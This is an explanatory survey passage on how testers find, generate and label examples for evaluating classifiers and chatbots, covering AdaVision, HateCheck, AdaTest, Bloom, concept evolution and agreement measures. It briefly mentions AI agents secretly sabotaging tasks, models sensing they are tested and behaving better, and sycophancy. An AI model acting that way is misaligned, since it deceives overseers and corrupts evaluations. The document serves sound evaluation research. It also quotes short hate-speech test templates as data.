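If a language model can recognise relevant examples, the obvious way to find more is to show it every comment. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, which uses a language model to check each item against a condition the user describes. Producing a slice from 553,000 tokens of data cost between $0.26 and $1.70. If comments average 40 tokens, the 15,000 comments in a Kaleidoscope dataset contain 600,000 tokens, so a moderator could afford to check them all.

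Checking every item with a strong model becomes too expensive for very large collections. *Falcon* (Liu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, in which a cheaper method settles the clear cases and passes the rest to a strong model. *CascadeFilter* (2026) also uses a small model first, on the grounds that neither keywords nor embedding similarity can reliably judge a condition such as whether an article supports a claim.

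*Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still uses embeddings, but only to group the items into clusters with k-means. A language model then judges a sample from each cluster. If the sample mostly agrees, the other items in the cluster get the same answer. If the sample is mixed, the method splits the cluster and tries again. This took between 1.28 and 355 times fewer calls to the language model than earlier methods, with comparable accuracy. The Reddit participants did something similar when they skimmed a cluster and accepted all of it, but nothing made them split a mixed one. Hou and colleagues also found that the further apart two items' embeddings were, the less likely the items were to get the same answer. For some conditions, agreement fell only gradually with distance, so closeness was a weaker guide to whether items would get the same answer.

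Tchuindjo and colleagues built most of their tasks with a method that a tester could also use to grow a set. A language model read each document once and described one feature of it, such as the stance a tweet implied. The researchers then grouped the descriptions instead of the documents. A moderator could have a model describe what each comment encourages readers to do. "Stopped eating after six and lost twenty pounds, just saying" might then be grouped with ordinary diet advice.

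Filters need a description of the concept, which many users can't write at the start but probably can after a few rounds of accepting and rejecting comments. The filter may also miss the same kinds of comments as the target model. If neither recognises a certain kind of covert racism, the filter will leave out exactly the comments that the target model would miss, so it is sensible to read a sample of what the filter rejected.

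### Steering the search towards failures

Kaleidoscope's search does not depend on how the target model behaves. AdaVision, which Gao and colleagues built to test image models, searches specifically for failures. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision uses CLIP to find matching images in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with text. It runs the target model on them, and the user marks some of the results as passes, failures or off topic.

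For the next search, AdaVision picks up to three of the marked images that are on topic. It gives each one a score of 1 − y·s, where y is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and s is the target model's confidence, from 0 to 1. A confident failure scores close to 2 and a confident pass close to 0, and images with higher scores are more likely to be picked. AdaVision blends the chosen images' embeddings into one, qᵢ, using random weights. It then combines this with the embedding of the topic's name, qₜ:

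q = [sin((1 − λ)θ) · qᵢ + sin(λθ) · qₜ] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the two embeddings and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The search uses only the images at λ = 0, only the name at λ = 1, and a mixture of the two in between.

AdaVision picks a few images afresh each time rather than averaging the whole set, and the topic's name should help limit drift. The tool removes near-copies of images the user has already marked. Two small classifiers trained on the user's marks then move likely failures to the top of the list and likely off-topic images to the bottom.

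Gao and colleagues first tested the search alone. For 12 broad topics, such as "a photo of a banana", one of them labelled the first 100 images that AdaVision found and the first 100 from a search that used only the topic's name. Once AdaVision had found a few failures, it found others much faster.

In a larger study, 40 people with some graduate-level training in the field each did two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, one with AdaVision and one with a non-adaptive version. Participants found close to twice as many failures with AdaVision. Gao and colleagues counted a topic as a bug once a participant had found eight or ten failures in it, depending on the task. With AdaVision, 28 of the 40 participants found at least one bug, compared with 16 using the non-adaptive version, and 12 found two or more, compared with one. However, the non-adaptive version also lacked AdaVision's topic suggestions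 and automatic sorting, so the adaptive search may account for only part of the difference.

Topics that people found using AdaVision had a failure rate of 28% on new photos, compared with 7% to 9% for Domino's topics. Gao and colleagues then tried the same AdaVision topics on ResNet-50, a weaker classifier that the users had never tested. It failed on 57% of the images, compared with 20% to 25% for topics that Domino had found by analysing ResNet-50 itself.

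The comparison somewhat favoured AdaVision, because the researchers used the five topics with the most failures in each category and took the new images from the same collection that the users had searched. But the original classifier still failed 23% of the time on images from a Google search for the same topics, so the results didn't depend entirely on that collection.

Gao and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the person searching. One of Domino's descriptions, of a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, made sense, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new images that matched it. A person using AdaVision would have seen the classifier pass on most of those images and could have changed the topic.

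The tool still depends on CLIP and on the images available. CLIP's searches get worse as descriptions get more complicated, especially when they involve several relationships between objects. LAION-5B covers everyday scenes well but may not suit specialised fields such as medical or satellite imagery. A tester in one of those fields can replace LAION-5B with another collection or, as Gao and colleagues suggest, with a model that generates images.

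## Growing the set with newly written examples

A search can only return what somebody has already written. Suresh and colleagues used a dataset of 15,000 comments for each subreddit. If one comment in 10,000 fits a concept, a dataset of that size will probably hold one or two examples, and collecting 120 would take about 1.2 million comments. A team whose product hasn't launched has nothing to search. Some behaviour people want to test for, such as an AI agent secretly sabotaging its own task, may not have appeared in anyone's logs yet.

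In these cases somebody has to write the examples, though templates and language models can now generate most of them. But an invented comment may be one that nobody would post, or may not be an example of the concept.

### One sentence, seven groups

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test for hate speech classifiers, mostly from templates. They drew 59 things to test from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They kept the 29 for which they could write short English texts with a clear right answer. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about which jokes are hateful. Eighteen of the tests cover kinds of hate, such as threats or insults phrased as questions. The other 11 cover text that resembles hate but isn't hateful, such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die".

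As in CheckList, each HateCheck template produces a sentence for every combination of words that can fill its gaps. Most of the templates have a single gap for one of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. The 460 templates produced 3,495 test cases, and the researchers wrote another 406 by hand.

Templates are very good for comparing groups because only the name of the group changes. One classifier correctly labelled only 35% of the sentences about women, but 69% to 74% of the same sentences about each of the other six groups. It would be hard to make such a clean comparison with real comments, since people insult women and immigrants in different ways.

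The harmless sentences were just as useful for finding errors. Perspective, a popular moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored over 95% on 11 of the 18 tests of hateful text, but only 3.8% on harmless sentences like "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die". It also flagged most comments that quoted hate in order to condemn it. A tester who had collected only hateful examples would have missed these errors and overrated Perspective.

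Five annotators judged each case, and at least four of them agreed with the intended label 99.4% of the time. Röttger and colleagues removed the 22 cases that fell short, along with everything else from the same templates, which left 3,728. Agreement was this high partly because the sentences are simple, averaging fewer than nine words. Hateful posts online are rarely written this neatly. A shared template also misses prejudices about one particular group, such as the belief that immigrants are criminals.

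The templates don't always carry over to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages, but it leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

### Instructions instead of templates

In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) used the language model GPT-3.5 to write examples for most of the same tests. They asked it for 40 messages for each group and each kind of text, such as ones that "express strong negative emotions" against the group.

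GPT-3.5 didn't always follow the researchers' instructions. When they asked for harmless uses of words that can also be slurs, one of its messages praised the Islamic call to prayer and contained no such word. So they filtered the messages with a second model, which judges whether one statement follows from another. If a sentence is supposed to negate something hateful, the filter first checks for a negation, then deletes the negating words and checks whether the rest is hateful. Filtering reduced the set from 5,874 messages to 4,731.

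Jin and colleagues had people check the messages about transgender people and those aimed at no protected group. After filtering, about 93% had the intended label, hateful or harmless. An expert found that 89% also fitted the test they were written for, up from 83% before filtering. Crowdworkers put this at 79%, but the three who judged each message all agreed only about half the time, so the expert's figure is probably more useful.

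If 7% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to fail on about 7% of the set. HateCheck has far fewer wrong labels, but the messages from GPT-3.5 are more varied and often harder to classify. HateBERT, one of the better classifiers at the time, did worse on them than on HateCheck's templated messages for 10 of 13 kinds of hate. Many of the messages it missed, such as "Do gays not see that their relationships are unnatural?", contained no slurs or swearing.

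For harmless text, the result was mostly the opposite, with HateBERT doing worse on the templates in 7 of 11 tests. It tended to rate template sentences as more hateful, whether or not they were hateful. A tester who has the resources for both methods should probably use both.

### AdaTest's testing loop

Jin and colleagues generated all their messages before testing any classifier on them. AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced, uses the target model's mistakes to guide what a language model writes next. It works like this:

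1. The user provides a few tests on one topic. Each has a text and an expected result, for example that a sentiment classifier should not rate "I am a black woman" as negative.
2. AdaTest puts several tests, seven by default, into a prompt for GPT-3. It favours varied tests and ones that the target model fails or nearly fails. The worst failures tend to go near the end of the prompt, where they have the most influence.
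3. GPT-3 writes new candidates, usually between 25 and 150.
4. AdaTest runs the target model on all of them and lists the likeliest failures first.
5. The user reads the top few, accepts the valid ones and sorts them into topics.
6. AdaTest draws on the accepted tests for the next prompt.

The user can start without knowing of any failures. One person began with "This is not good", which the classifier gave a probability of 0 of being positive. They then accepted similar complaints written by GPT-3 about a pizza (0.28), Thai escargot (0.6) and finally eggs ("I didn't think the eggs were very good", 0.94). The classifier's error grew with each sentence, so each new prompt led GPT-3 to write sentences that the classifier was more likely to get wrong.

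In another example from Microsoft, where Ribeiro and Lundberg worked, the classifier handled "I have never been happier" correctly but rated "I don't think that I've ever seen a nicer town" as negative. Mistakes like this are obvious once seen, but they depend on wording so specific that few people would think to try it.

Putting failures first also brings bad tests to the top. "I'm tired of being silenced" appeared as a failure because the topic's rule was that sentences should not be classified as negative. The sentence is negative, so the classifier was right and the test was wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates have the wrong expected result and that the classifier is right 95% of the time. It will fail about 4.5 of the 90 good tests and about 9.5 of the 10 bad ones. About two thirds of the apparent failures will then be bad tests, so users who accept everything at the top of the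 list will get a misleading set.

AdaTest also fits the set to one target model. When Ribeiro and Lundberg tested Google's classifier with a set developed on Microsoft's, they found failures in most topics immediately. They found none in the immigration topic until they had GPT-3 write another round of tests for Google's classifier. A company comparing the two classifiers on the original immigration tests would have thought that Google's had no problem with that topic.

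### The two user studies

Ribeiro and Lundberg first compared AdaTest with CheckList, the earlier template tool, in a study of ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing. The participants tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early language model, as an autocomplete system. Each person did eight tasks, four with each tool. A task began with four tests that the target model passed, and the participant had eight minutes to find as many failures as possible on the same topic.

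Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. AdaTest did worse in only one of the 80 sessions, by a single test. The comparison was fair because the researchers randomised the order of the tools, gave CheckList a similar interface with live results, and excluded invalid tests and near-duplicates from the count. Participants found many failures even on two topics where earlier CheckList tests had found failure rates of 4% and 0% for the same classifier. For example, the classifier rated "I really like this place" as neutral, although it got "I really liked this place" right.

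The other study involved 24 Americans with no background in programming or data science, half progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements, on both left-wing and right-wing topics, that Perspective would rate as toxic. For each topic they spent five minutes with a tool similar to Dynabench, a website where people type in examples to try to fool a model. This version updated the model's prediction at every keystroke. They then spent ten minutes with AdaTest and found about ten times as many failures per minute.

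This comparison is weaker because participants always used AdaTest second, after spending five minutes learning what Perspective got wrong. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that this practice could account for at most a factor of 2.5, based on how much people improved with the Dynabench-like tool between their first topic and their second. AdaTest would still be about four times as fast. But participants also had twice as long with AdaTest. Each round builds on the last, so the later minutes may have been the most productive, and five minutes of AdaTest could have shown a smaller advantage.

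Participants had to role-play when they wrote statements for the other political side. Six more people then judged whether they might appropriately post the statements written for their own side. They approved statements by people who shared their politics twice as often as statements by people who were pretending to. A language model can supply the sentences, but the person accepting them still needs to know what the group would say.

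AdaTest seems to help with variety as well as speed. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked a bilingual speaker with no technical background to find English sentences that a commercial system would translate into Portuguese with the wrong gender. Without AdaTest, the speaker combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and jobs, and found four failures. The speaker found 32 failures with AdaTest, covering 30 subjects and 27 predicates. This was one person on one task, but it fits the experts' results. Ribeiro and Lundberg also used the tests to repair the target models.

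### Asking for tests in plain language

Users of AdaTest mainly steer GPT-3 by choosing examples. A moderator who wants comments that hint at where to watch a film for free, without naming a website, would have to write a few first and hope that GPT-3 reproduced the right feature. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) presents AdaTest++, which keeps this method but also lets the moderator ask for such comments directly.

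Many people find it hard to know what to ask for, so Rastogi and colleagues watched six researchers who specialise in the harms of algorithms test a sentiment classifier. One saw that it had rated "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would misread any sentence that starts with good news and ends with bad. Another had the same idea about staff reviews and wanted sentences about an employee who tries hard but has a slight fault. Rastogi and colleagues turned strategies like these into five prompts with blanks to fill in. People who don't know where to begin can use one of them to get a list of the kinds of test that a subject might need.

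Six employees of a technology company then used AdaTest++ for 30 minutes each. Three looked for bias against particular identities in a sentiment classifier, and three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot. On average, the first group found about 28 failures each and the second about 20. They came from these sources:

| Source of the failing test | Sentiment classifier | Question-answering bot |
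|---|---|---|
| Participant wrote it | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| AdaTest's original method | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Prompts with blanks | 10.1 | 7.3 |

The prompts were most useful when participants already had a suspicion. One asked for sentences that explain a situation and refer to somebody's criminal history, and found eight failures. Another tried to get neutral sentences about prejudice against Mormons and thought there was "a goldmine in here somewhere", but couldn't work out how to word the request.

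The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that plain requests are faster than examples. Participants found 0.83 failures per minute, within the range of 0.6 to 2 from the AdaTest studies, although they had less help than most AdaTest participants, who started with an assigned topic and some tests.

When people can ask for any example, they can also easily ask only for examples that support what they already believe. The participant who suspected bias against Mormons asked for sentences that showed it, but not for ordinary sentences about Mormons, which would have shown whether mentioning Mormons was the problem. Two people who thought the bot couldn't do arithmetic didn't save the questions it got right. Their sets would make the bot look worse at arithmetic than it is, and would make it harder for a developer to tell which sums cause trouble. A simple remedy would be to also ask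 for the opposite of each request.

### Bloom

AdaTest needs a person in every round. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that can produce a whole set from a description of a behaviour. One behaviour they tested was "delusional sycophancy", in which a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, such as a belief that they can communicate with their pet by telepathy.

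Bloom works in several stages. In the understanding stage, a language model reads the description and any example conversations the researcher has supplied, then writes a fuller account of what to measure and how the behaviour might come about. In the ideation stage, a model invents scenarios, each specifying the situation, the user, the instructions and any tools the target model will have, and an example of how the behaviour might appear.

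In the rollout stage, another model acts out each scenario with the target model. It writes the opening message, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target model uses. The conversation continues until it reaches a limit or the target model shows the behaviour. A judge model then scores the conversation.

Two runs of Bloom may produce different examples. Even when two target models get the same scenario, their conversations can differ because the simulated user responds to each model's replies. Gupta and colleagues therefore advise people to publish Bloom's settings with their results. They also provide a way to give every model identical prompts in conversations with a single question and answer. But Bloom can't guarantee that two cases will differ by exactly one word, so templates are still better for comparing how a model treats women and immigrants.

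One setting controls how many of the scenarios are really different:

number of separate scenarios = diversity setting × number of cases

With a diversity of 0.2 and 50 cases, the model invents ten scenarios and writes four variants of each. If the target model behaves the same way in every version of a scenario, the 50 cases carry about as much information as ten. Gupta and colleagues found that this is often roughly true. In some scenarios nearly all the versions led to the behaviour, in others almost none did, and in the rest the results varied a lot. A higher diversity setting covers more of the concept, and a lower one shows whether small changes matter.

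### Ten models with odd habits

Nobody knows how often a model flatters people, so Bloom's figure can't be checked against a correct one. Gupta and colleagues instead tested whether Bloom could tell an ordinary Claude model from one instructed to behave oddly. They wrote ten sets of instructions, for habits such as flattering the user, defending the moral worth of objects and becoming increasingly peppy. For each habit, Bloom generated 50 conversations with the odd model and 50 with the ordinary one, and the researchers repeated this three times. They hid the instructions from the models that ran and scored the conversations.

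Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one in nine of the ten cases. According to the chart in Anthropic's announcement, the model that defended objects did so strongly in about 70% of conversations, while the ordinary model did so in almost none. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read those conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the one instructed to.

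This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong habit, but most real problems are subtler. The test was also easy because the researchers used the same description of each habit to instruct the odd model and to set up Bloom. A moderator's idea of "covert racism" could easily differ more from Bloom's reading of the term.

Giving Bloom example conversations didn't noticeably improve the separation, but another experiment suggests that examples can still be useful. Gupta and colleagues tested whether models favour themselves when they act as judges. With examples, Bloom wrote scenarios that presented several items and marked one as the target model's own work. Without examples, it tended to write less direct tests, such as ranking anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method like Claude's. Models favoured themselves more often when Bloom was given one example,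 and further examples of the same kind made little difference. Both kinds of scenario are reasonable, but they test different versions of the concept, so a tester who cares which one they get should supply an example.

### The model that writes the questions

The model used to generate the questions also affects the set. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom with different models to write sets of 100 questions for testing political bias, and another model classified the slant of each question. They repeated every version three times. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral. Grok 4 wrote far more questions with a strong Democratic slant than the other models, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a strong conservative slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions asking for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy.

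The researchers then changed other settings while keeping Claude Opus 4.1 as the writer. Giving the model two example questions, one from each side of politics, made the new questions more charged in both directions. Letting it search the web, and suggesting that it look at the two main parties' websites, made them neutral and heavily focused on policy. The effect of less reasoning before writing is less clear. According to the main text, it made no meaningful difference, but according to the appendix, turning off extended reasoning gave an almost perfect balance between left and right.

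Newer models have replaced all of these, and their slants may be different, but anybody who generates a set still faces the same problem. A model might stay balanced on dry questions about tax policy but not on angry ones, so its failure rate for "political bias" could depend on whether GPT-5 or Grok 4 wrote the questions. A tester can deal with this by deciding on the mix first, say 20 questions of each slant, and generating until each group is full.

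The generating model may also make the test easier for itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this mainly in machine translation. They found that the texts a model writes for a test tend to favour that model, even when it is instructed to make them diverse, because its style makes them too similar. The effect grew when the same model also did the scoring, and it was strong enough that every model ranked itself first. However, *Silencer* (2025) reports that some models do worse on tests they generate themselves.

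Some evidence suggests that the choice of generator can matter less. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses scenarios about giving people support, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 for four subject areas and by GPT-5.4 for three. Each model family kept its characteristic pattern of behaviour across all seven areas. But no area had scenarios from both writers, so we can't tell how much an area's results would have changed with the other writer. Generating half of each set with a different company's model would be a better check.

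### Are the scenarios realistic?

An unrealistic scenario can spoil a test because the target model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a real user. Gupta and colleagues found that several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4, repeatedly wrote that they seemed to be in a test. Several research groups have since asked people to check generated scenarios.

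Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested models on 904 scenarios. They generated some with Bloom's understanding and ideation stages, others with a second automated tool, and wrote the rest by hand. People reviewed all the machine-written scenarios before including them. Five raters then scored each of 100 scenarios from 1 to 5. The paper calls the average score, 4.10, "overall realism", but it includes ratings for clarity (4.35), importance (4.23) and fit with the behaviour (4.17). The two ratings that deal most directly with realism were lower, at 3.86 for whether the scenario was likely to occur and 3.91 for whether the exchange felt natural. Petrova and Burden point out that some scenarios are deliberate attacks, which would be unusual in normal use.

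In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) started from something closer to seed examples. Experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk from AI agents. GPT-5.4 used these to write 100 more for each risk, and an automated filter kept 60 of them. With the experts' scenarios, this made 1,072 in total. Two people then each checked ten of the generated scenarios for each risk, rating how realistic they were, whether they had the right risk label and how well their tools suited the task. They passed the scenarios in 95.9% of their 320 judgments.

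A pass required only a 3 out of 5, or "acceptable", on all three ratings. The researchers also took the first ten scenarios that the filter had kept, though picking ten at random would have taken no more work. If the filter's order followed its scores, the two people saw the highest-scoring scenarios, and the other 50 may be worse.

Checking new examples can also show what needs fixing. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) generates text games that give a model the chance to cooperate, deceive or betray. When fixed scripts controlled the other players, reviewers found only 13 of 30 games realistic. The researchers then let a language model handle most of the other players' moves and conversation, keeping the script for moments that mattered to the test, and reviewers found 29 of 30 realistic. Adapting existing games also succeeded far more often than inventing new ones. About 74% of the accepted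 designs based on existing games made it through construction and automated checks, compared with 26% for newly invented games.

All these reviewers judged scenarios one at a time, and a person working that way may not notice that 40 of them tell nearly the same story. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that such repetition is a risk even when the instructions call for variety. Kaleidoscope's clustering would help, since a tester could put the generated examples on the same map as any real ones they have. If the new examples form one tight clump while the real ones are spread out, the generator has covered only a small part of the concept.

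## Deciding which examples belong to the concept

Somebody has to decide which candidates to keep, whether they come from a search or from a language model. The initial idea of the concept rarely settles every case. A moderator collecting diet advice will soon come across something like "my doctor told me to cut out salt" and have to decide whether repeating a doctor's advice counts as giving advice.

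### Splitting a concept

One participant in the Kaleidoscope study was collecting examples of "racism". As she read the search results, she noticed that some comments were openly offensive while others hid racist views in long arguments, so she made two sets. Another participant was collecting examples of "self-promotion" but kept getting comments she considered "general spam", which she put in a separate set. Suresh and colleagues suspect that both would have found these distinctions hard to draw before seeing the comments.

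Splitting a set can change what a tester learns from it. Suppose 80 of 100 racist comments are open and 20 are disguised, and the model flags 85% of the open ones and 10% of the disguised ones. On the combined set it flags 70%. The model catches most of the open comments and hardly any of the disguised ones, but a moderator who sees only the combined figure might think it misses racist comments more or less at random. Splitting also makes each set smaller. Two flagged comments out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%, so the moderator would need to find more disguised comments.

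Kaleidoscope's participants saw borderline cases only when a search happened to return them. *Agile Deliberation* presents a system for image classifiers that shows users such cases deliberately, using strategies its designers took from content moderators. The system first breaks the user's concept into a hierarchy of narrower ones, then shows the user borderline images and adjusts the classifier to fit their answers, which may change along the way. The designers tested it in 18 sessions of 90 minutes each, far longer than Kaleidoscope's participants spent on a set.

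Some comments are hard to place from their text alone. "Sure you did" could be a fake callout or a friendly reply, depending on the comment above it. Several participants had trouble with comments like this. Suresh and colleagues deliberately left out the surrounding conversation so that people would see only what the models were given. This seems like the wrong choice for deciding membership. If a model misses a real accusation because it wasn't given the conversation, the accusation still stays up, and the test should count that as a failure.

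### Concept evolution

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term *concept evolution* for the way a person's idea of a category changes while they label examples of it. This change can make the labels inconsistent. For example, a moderator may apply one definition of an acceptable comment in the first ten minutes and a different one in the last ten.

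Amershi's 2016 talk *Better Machine Learning Through Data* describes an experiment in which nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed the label on about 37. Six of the nine showed a significant change on a test of symmetry, which checks whether labels moved more in one direction than the other. Careless slips should go both ways about equally, so these six people had probably become stricter or more lenient.

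Their remedy was structured labelling, which lets people make named groups within each category instead of only sorting items into "cat" and "not cat". Somebody who isn't sure about lions can put all the lion pages in one group and decide later. If they change their mind, they move the whole group at once. An assisted version also recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items that might help with the decision.

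People who used structured labelling revised their labels significantly more than people who used the ordinary method. They also labelled more consistently and preferred structured labelling. The extra revisions are a good sign because they let people bring old decisions into line with new ones. A moderator building the concept "insulting mods" could likewise keep the long rants from the first search in a named group until it becomes clear whether r/news would want them removed.

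More revision isn't always better, though. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports on people who labelled attempts at social influence. They agreed only moderately with one another and with their own earlier labels. With practice they became faster and more confident, and wrote more detailed comments on the influencer's intentions. But the groups that changed fewer labels between rounds tended to show more signs of improvement. Growing confidence is therefore weak evidence that a moderator has settled on a good boundary.

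### Criteria drift

People also change their minds about what counts as a good answer. This matters more for chatbots than for classifiers, because a tester can see at once whether a classifier flagged a comment but has to judge whether a chatbot's reply was acceptable.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to create automatic checks on a language model's answers. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners gave some of its answers a thumbs up or thumbs down, and EvalGen looked for checks that matched their grades.

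Five of the nine participants wanted to add new criteria when they saw an unexpected kind of bad answer. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model gave such answers, both wanted to accept those in which *most* of the items were proper nouns. The researchers call these changes *criteria drift*.

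The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they had to grade answers to work out their criteria. One participant who had chosen criteria before grading later said that the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples before starting. More time might not have solved the problem. The researchers doubt that criteria ever settle completely, since they depend partly on what the model produces, which will change with a new model.

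### "Not Sure"

The original AdaTest allowed only two verdicts on each result, pass and fail. AdaTest++ added "Not Sure". Rastogi and colleagues gave three reasons for this: people's concepts evolve, they disagree about social questions, and no task description covers every possible input. The tool moves the unsure cases to a separate folder, where the user can review them together.

The six people in the AdaTest++ study used the new label more often for the question-answering bot than for the sentiment classifier. Those testing the classifier marked an average of 1.6 tests each as unsure, about 3% of the tests they saved. One was "She is a single mother who is working to support her children", which the classifier had rated as positive. The average was 6.3, or 13%, for the question-answering bot. One person asked it for 4 times 8 after stating, wrongly, that 2 times 8 is 18 and that 3 times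 8 is 27. The bot answered 32, which is correct arithmetic but doesn't follow the pattern in the question.

Without the third option, the testers would have had to label these cases as passes or failures. They saved an average of 19.6 failures and 21.3 passes for the bot. Counting every unsure case as a pass gives a failure rate of 42%, and counting every one as a failure gives 55%. The testers were looking for failures, so neither figure estimates how often the bot goes wrong in use, but the gap shows how much the rate depends on the unsure cases. Reporting both figures is more honest than forcing every case into pass or fail.

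The label can also be used when it's unclear whether an example belongs to the concept. A folder of comments that may or may not be covert racism is a good place to look for a distinction the tester hasn't yet put into words, but it's only useful if someone goes back to it.

### Moving the boundary to suit the result

If people can change a concept as they go, they can change it to get the answer they want. Suppose a set of xenophobic attacks contains 120 comments, and the model flags 90 and misses 30, a failure rate of 25%. A tester who hopes to use the model reads the 30 missed comments and decides that 12 aren't really xenophobic. Removing those 12 lowers the failure rate to 17% (18 of 108).

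Even if the tester is right about all 12, the new failure rate may be misleading, because they haven't reread the 90 flagged comments with the same scepticism. If 40% of those are just as doubtful, removing them too would leave 54 flagged comments and 18 missed ones, and the failure rate would be 25% again. The missed comments may well be more doubtful than the flagged ones, but the tester can't know that without rereading both groups.

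This doesn't require bad faith. The two practitioners who relaxed their rule about proper nouns had no stake in the model's success, yet they moved the standard towards what the model was already doing. Some Kaleidoscope participants looked at the comments a model had missed and found them less severe than the rest. One said, "These aren't really the worst thing". That is a good reason to tolerate the failures, but not to take the comments out of the set. Somebody who wants to discredit a model can also bias the set against it by accepting every doubtful example that it gets wrong.

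The simplest protection is to decide which examples belong to the concept before looking at the target model's outputs. Kaleidoscope's users can do this because they build sets and run tests in separate parts of the screen, although nothing stops them from editing a set after a test. AdaTest makes this harder because it lists likely failures first. With AdaTest, a second person who can't see the outputs could check which examples belong.

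Testers should be free to change the concept's boundary later if outputs raise a question that nobody had thought of. One EvalGen user noticed that the model sometimes copied hashtags from a tweet and sometimes gave only the name, as in "Nike" instead of "#Nike". The user had to decide whether the name alone was acceptable, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Any new boundary should apply to the whole set, and the report should give the failure rate before and after the change.

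Short written reasons make changes to the concept's boundary easier to check. If a note reads "rejected: complains about a ban but insults nobody", a colleague can look for accepted comments that the same reason would exclude. Rejected examples are also worth keeping, because some may belong when the boundary widens. The rest can serve as near misses that the model should not treat as part of the concept.

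When a definition changes, somebody has to relabel the old items. If that is too much trouble, people can end up sticking to labels they no longer agree with. One EvalGen user twice gave an answer a bad grade that they didn't believe in, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes reducing the work with software that finds the items a new definition might affect, relabels those it can settle, and sends only the ambiguous ones to people. Suppose a subreddit decides that self-promotion no longer includes links from members who have posted at least ten other comments, or links that answer somebody's question. Software can count the comments, but a person may have to judge whether a link answers the question.

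### What wrong members do to the result

Even with a settled boundary, some examples will end up on the wrong side of it. Let e be the share of a set that doesn't belong, t the rate at which the model flags true members, and w the rate at which it flags the others. Then

observed rate = (1 − e) · t + e · w

If 10% of the set doesn't belong, and the model flags 70% of true members but only 10% of the others, the observed rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 64%. The apparent failure rate is 36% instead of 30% because harmless comments that the model correctly left unflagged are counted as failures.

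Wrong members can also reverse a comparison between models by favouring one that flags too many comments. Suppose a second model flags 68% of true members and 60% of the others. It misses more attacks than the first model and flags far more harmless comments, but its observed rate is higher, at 0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 67%.

Accepting whole clusters unread makes this more likely. Embeddings group comments largely by subject, so the comments that don't belong in a cluster of attacks on immigrants will often be ones defending immigrants. These tend to resemble one another, so a model will probably treat most of them alike, and the errors won't cancel out. A single unread cluster of 12 such comments makes up 10% of a set of 120. The remedy is to read all 120, which takes 20 minutes at ten seconds each.

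To find examples that were wrongly left out, the tester has to read a sample of the rejected comments as well as the members of the set. If the participant who was collecting racist comments had kept only the openly offensive ones, every comment in the set would have belonged there. But with the figures from the earlier example, the model would have flagged 85% of them, compared with 70% of racist comments as a whole.

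### When people disagree

So far there has been one tester with one concept, but most communities have several moderators. Two people can agree on the wording of a rule and still apply it differently. All nine EvalGen users had a rule against hashtags in answers. One took it to mean that the model should ignore anything that appeared only as a hashtag, so "#Nike" should produce nothing. Another wanted "Nike" in the answer without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second.

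To find such differences, two moderators can sort the same comments separately and count how often they agree. The raw count can be flattering. If each accepts 80 of 100 comments, they will agree on about 68 by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common measure called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If the two agree on 84 comments, the observed disagreement is 0.16 and the expected disagreement is 0.32, so alpha is about 0.5. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

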